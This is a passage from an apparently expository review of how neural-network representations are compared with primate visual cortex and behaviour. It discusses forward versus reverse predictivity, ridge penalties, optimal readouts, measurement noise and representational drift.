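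This supports the idea that networks and brains share the features most relevant to behaviour. However, a unit that responds to almost nothing would be hard to predict from IT and would also predict behaviour badly, whether or not the network resembled a brain. A more direct test would be to switch off the units that are hard to predict from IT and see whether the network's choices become more like people's.

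Extra features may also explain why better forward scores don't always come with a better match to behaviour. According to a talk summary, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, increasing a network's capacity or optimising it for a single task raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity, while training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives improved both. A larger network gives the regression more features to use, and more of them may have no counterpart in IT.

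Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry directly. They trained ResNet-50 networks with SimCLR and added a penalty that made the eigenvalues of one layer fall off more steeply. With the steepest spectra, IT recordings explained 29% of the variance in that layer's units, up from 12%. They also combined the forward score $F$ and the reverse score $R$ into a single figure,

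$$\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

which rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss of forward predictivity as modest. But if these figures describe the same networks, the formula implies that the forward score fell from at least 44% to about 33%.

A steeper spectrum concentrates the variance in fewer directions, which leaves IT less to predict, so the improvement need not mean that the network became more like a brain. In an extreme case, a network whose units all copied one IT neuron would have a perfect reverse score. The combined score also kept rising after the spectrum became steeper than the one reported for visual cortex, which suggests that the gain did not come just from matching the brain's spectrum. Kostousov and colleagues did not measure behaviour, so we don't know whether the change made the networks' decisions more human-like.

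### Features that the network does not use

Predicting in both directions doesn't reveal every mismatch. If a brain and a network both carry $s$ and $u$, each predicts the other perfectly. But if the brain bases its decisions on $s$ and the network bases its decisions on $u$, their decisions are uncorrelated. The regression finds weights that reproduce neural responses, and these need not match the weights the network uses to reach its decision.

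In an experiment by Prince and colleagues, two regressions predicted a face area about equally well but gave the largest weights to units with different roles in recognition. They also point out that a ReLU network passes on only positive activations, so later layers depend on which images make a unit active. Ridge regression allows negative weights, so it could turn a unit that responds to everything except faces into a good predictor of a face area, even though that unit passes nothing on when the image shows a face. They suggest that requiring the weights to be few and positive would keep the regression closer to how the network works.

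*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* limited how many network units could contribute to the prediction of each neuron. For V1, a network with random weights narrowed the gap to a trained network only when the regression could combine hundreds of units. Two networks can make the same predictions for every image even if one needs a single unit per neuron and the other needs all of its units. They would get the same ordinary score, but the difference could affect how easily later layers can use the information.

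Regression can also predict a brain area without using the network units that seem to be its natural counterparts. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* (2026) identified network units that respond selectively to a category, such as faces. It then fitted encoding models to human face, body and scene areas, first without these units and then with only them. The category-selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain areas.

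These results are good evidence that a regression may not rely on the features the network uses, but they don't measure how much this weakens the link between neural scores and behaviour. This mismatch can't explain Bo and colleagues' result, because they trained a new readout on each network's activations instead of using the network's own last layer. It is a more plausible explanation in studies that take a network's decisions from its last layer.

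### The puzzle of optimal readouts

Training new readouts makes the correlation of 0.30 harder to explain. Suppose two networks predict each other perfectly by linear regression, with unlimited images. Every weighted sum of one network's units is then also a weighted sum of the other's. For any target $z$, such as +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the optimal linear readout is the weighted sum closest to $z$. Both networks offer the same weighted sums, so the closest one is the same for both:

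$$Xw^* = Pz = Yv^*$$

Here $w^*$ and $v^*$ are the two sets of readout weights, and $P$ projects $z$ onto the weighted sums that the networks share. The readouts therefore agree on every image, including the ones they get wrong. This is a special case of the link that Harvey and colleagues proved between CCA and unpenalised readouts.

The weak correlation must therefore come from some departure from these ideal conditions. The possibilities are imperfect fits, penalties on large weights, averaging the two directions, and a narrow range of scores.

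Different networks never predict each other perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't apply exactly, but an imperfect score can still be informative. Suppose two networks each have 100 equally strong directions and share 60 of them. Each explains 60% of the other's variance, and for targets chosen at random, their optimal readouts correlate at 0.6 on average. For a particular target, the correlation could be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how much of the target lies along the shared directions. Seventeen of Bo and colleagues' 20 datasets use the same 16 categories, so combining the datasets would not average out much of this variation. But this variation should weaken other measures too, so it does not explain why CKA did better.

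**Penalties.** Suppose one network has units that respond as $s$ and $0.1u$, and another has units that respond as $0.1s$ and $u$, where $s$ and $u$ each have a variance of 1. Each predicts the other perfectly if the regression has no penalty. Now train a readout on each to report $s + u$, with a ridge penalty of 0.1 relative to these variances. The penalty keeps 91% of the strong signal and 9% of the weak one:

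| | Weight on $s$ in the output | Weight on $u$ in the output |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Second network | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The two outputs correlate at only 0.20. CKA between the networks is 0.02, so it is a much better guide to behaviour here than regression. Without the penalty, the readouts would agree exactly and the low CKA would be misleading.

Bo and colleagues' small image sets may have had the same effect as such a penalty. This would explain why CKA followed behaviour much better than CCA.

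Averaging the correlations from the two directions can hide the fact that only one network predicts the other well. In the earlier example, a trained pair with correlations of 0.7 in both directions had the same average as a mixed pair with 0.9 and 0.5. Squaring the correlations and combining them with Kostousov and colleagues' formula gives 0.49 for the trained pair and 0.38 for the mixed pair.

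Such a change could matter a great deal. In the earlier rough calculation, increasing linear predictivity's $d'$ from 0.55 to 1.5 would raise the correlation due to the grouping alone from 0.21 to 0.47.

**A narrow range of scores.** This is an unlikely cause in Bo and colleagues' study, which includes both trained and untrained networks and therefore a wide range of behaviour. It is much more plausible when researchers compare only good networks with brains. If the correlation is $r$ in a large collection and one keeps only networks whose scores have a fraction $k$ of the original spread, the expected correlation falls to

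$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

provided the relation is linear and the scatter around it stays the same. The whole collection of networks in the 2018 Brain-Score paper had a correlation of 0.86 between IT and behavioural scores. If the best networks covered a quarter of the spread, the formula would give 0.39. The 18 networks above 70% accuracy had a correlation of 0.19, and with so few networks, chance could account for the rest of the difference.

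For comparisons between networks, the evidence favours two causes: averaging the two directions of regression, and readouts that rely on strong directions in the representation. Averaging can't be the only cause, because Klabunde and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.02 for regression on BERT without including any untrained networks. CKA reached 0.48 on the same networks, so a narrow range of behaviour can't explain the difference either. However, Klabunde and colleagues used the networks' own class probabilities, so the argument about optimal readouts does not apply directly. Repeating Bo and colleagues' study with many more images, and reporting each direction of regression separately, would show how much each cause contributes.

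### Noise in the measurements

Random measurement error lowers the correlation between any two quantities. If their reliabilities are $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y}$$

Measurement noise lowers the correlation between neural responses and behaviour. Kostousov and colleagues correct for this by dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. They kept only IT sites with a reliability above 0.7, and Muzellec and Kar report a reliability of 0.89 for human performance on individual images. If an IT site with a reliability of 0.7 followed human performance perfectly, the measured correlation between them would still be only about 0.79.

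Measurement noise matters most in comparisons with brains and people. A trained network normally gives the same activations and answer each time it receives an image, so noise can explain little of the weak correlation between networks. A different set of images could still change the results.

Noise also shrinks a correlation towards zero without reversing it, so noise can't explain why increasing a network's capacity raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity.

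Correcting for noise doesn't make a small study more precise. For the 18 Brain-Score networks, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and 0.6. If both scores had a reliability of 0.5, the correction would double these limits to −0.6 and 1.2. The data would then be compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a perfect positive one.

### The same behaviour from different internals

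Even perfect measurements of neural similarity and behaviour need not agree. Braun, Grant and Saxe studied networks that compute $W_2W_1x$, where $x$ is the input, $W_1x$ gives the activations of a hidden layer, and $W_2$ turns these into an output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)$$

A later layer can undo an invertible change to the layer before it, so a network's hidden responses can change while its output stays the same. In one demonstration, researchers arranged a network's hidden responses to a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. They also changed the activations of a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits for 1,024 training images, without altering any of its answers on the training set.

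Regression follows behaviour better than CKA and RSA when networks differ only by such a $Q$, because the change does not affect regression scores but can greatly lower CKA and RSA scores.

Regression does worse when a hidden layer also carries information that the task doesn't require. Braun, Grant and Saxe call a solution with such a layer *task-agnostic*. In *task-specific* solutions, which keep the weights or the hidden activity as small as possible, the training data determine the geometry completely.

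The researchers compared hidden layers from networks that computed the same function and from networks that computed different ones. Linear predictivity was on average only slightly higher when the function was the same. Whether the layers were task-specific or task-agnostic mattered more. Task-agnostic layers carried more information, so they were the best predictors when the functions differed. Among networks that computed the same function, predictivity was lowest from task-specific layers to task-agnostic ones. The problem with one-way prediction thus also appears in networks whose functions are known exactly. The simulations used small linear networks, and the researchers leave a systematic study of other tasks and settings to future work.

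Their theory also suggests why systems that behave similarly might still have similar representations. They prove that tolerance of noise in the weights favours task-specific solutions, while good performance on new data and tolerance of noisy inputs do not. In the digit network, adding idle units, duplicating units or rescaling them left the output unchanged but made performance more sensitive to noise in the weights. Duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out. Synapses in brains fluctuate, so brains may be under pressure to use task-specific representations, though the theory does not show how strong that pressure is.

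A brain's responses can also change while behaviour stays the same. Experiments have found that neural responses to the same stimulus drift over time even when an animal's perception seems stable. Braun, Grant and Saxe reproduced this drift in their networks. The output stayed the same while the hidden layer drifted, but a decoder trained on the original activations soon failed.

A perfect correlation between neural and behavioural similarity is therefore the wrong target. The NeuroAI Turing Test of Feather and colleagues sets a standard for how similar a model should be to a brain, but not for how closely that similarity should follow behaviour. To set this second standard, researchers could test whether pairs of people with more similar neural responses also make more similar decisions. If the correlation across pairs of people were only 0.4, researchers would have little reason to expect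 a higher one when comparing networks with people.
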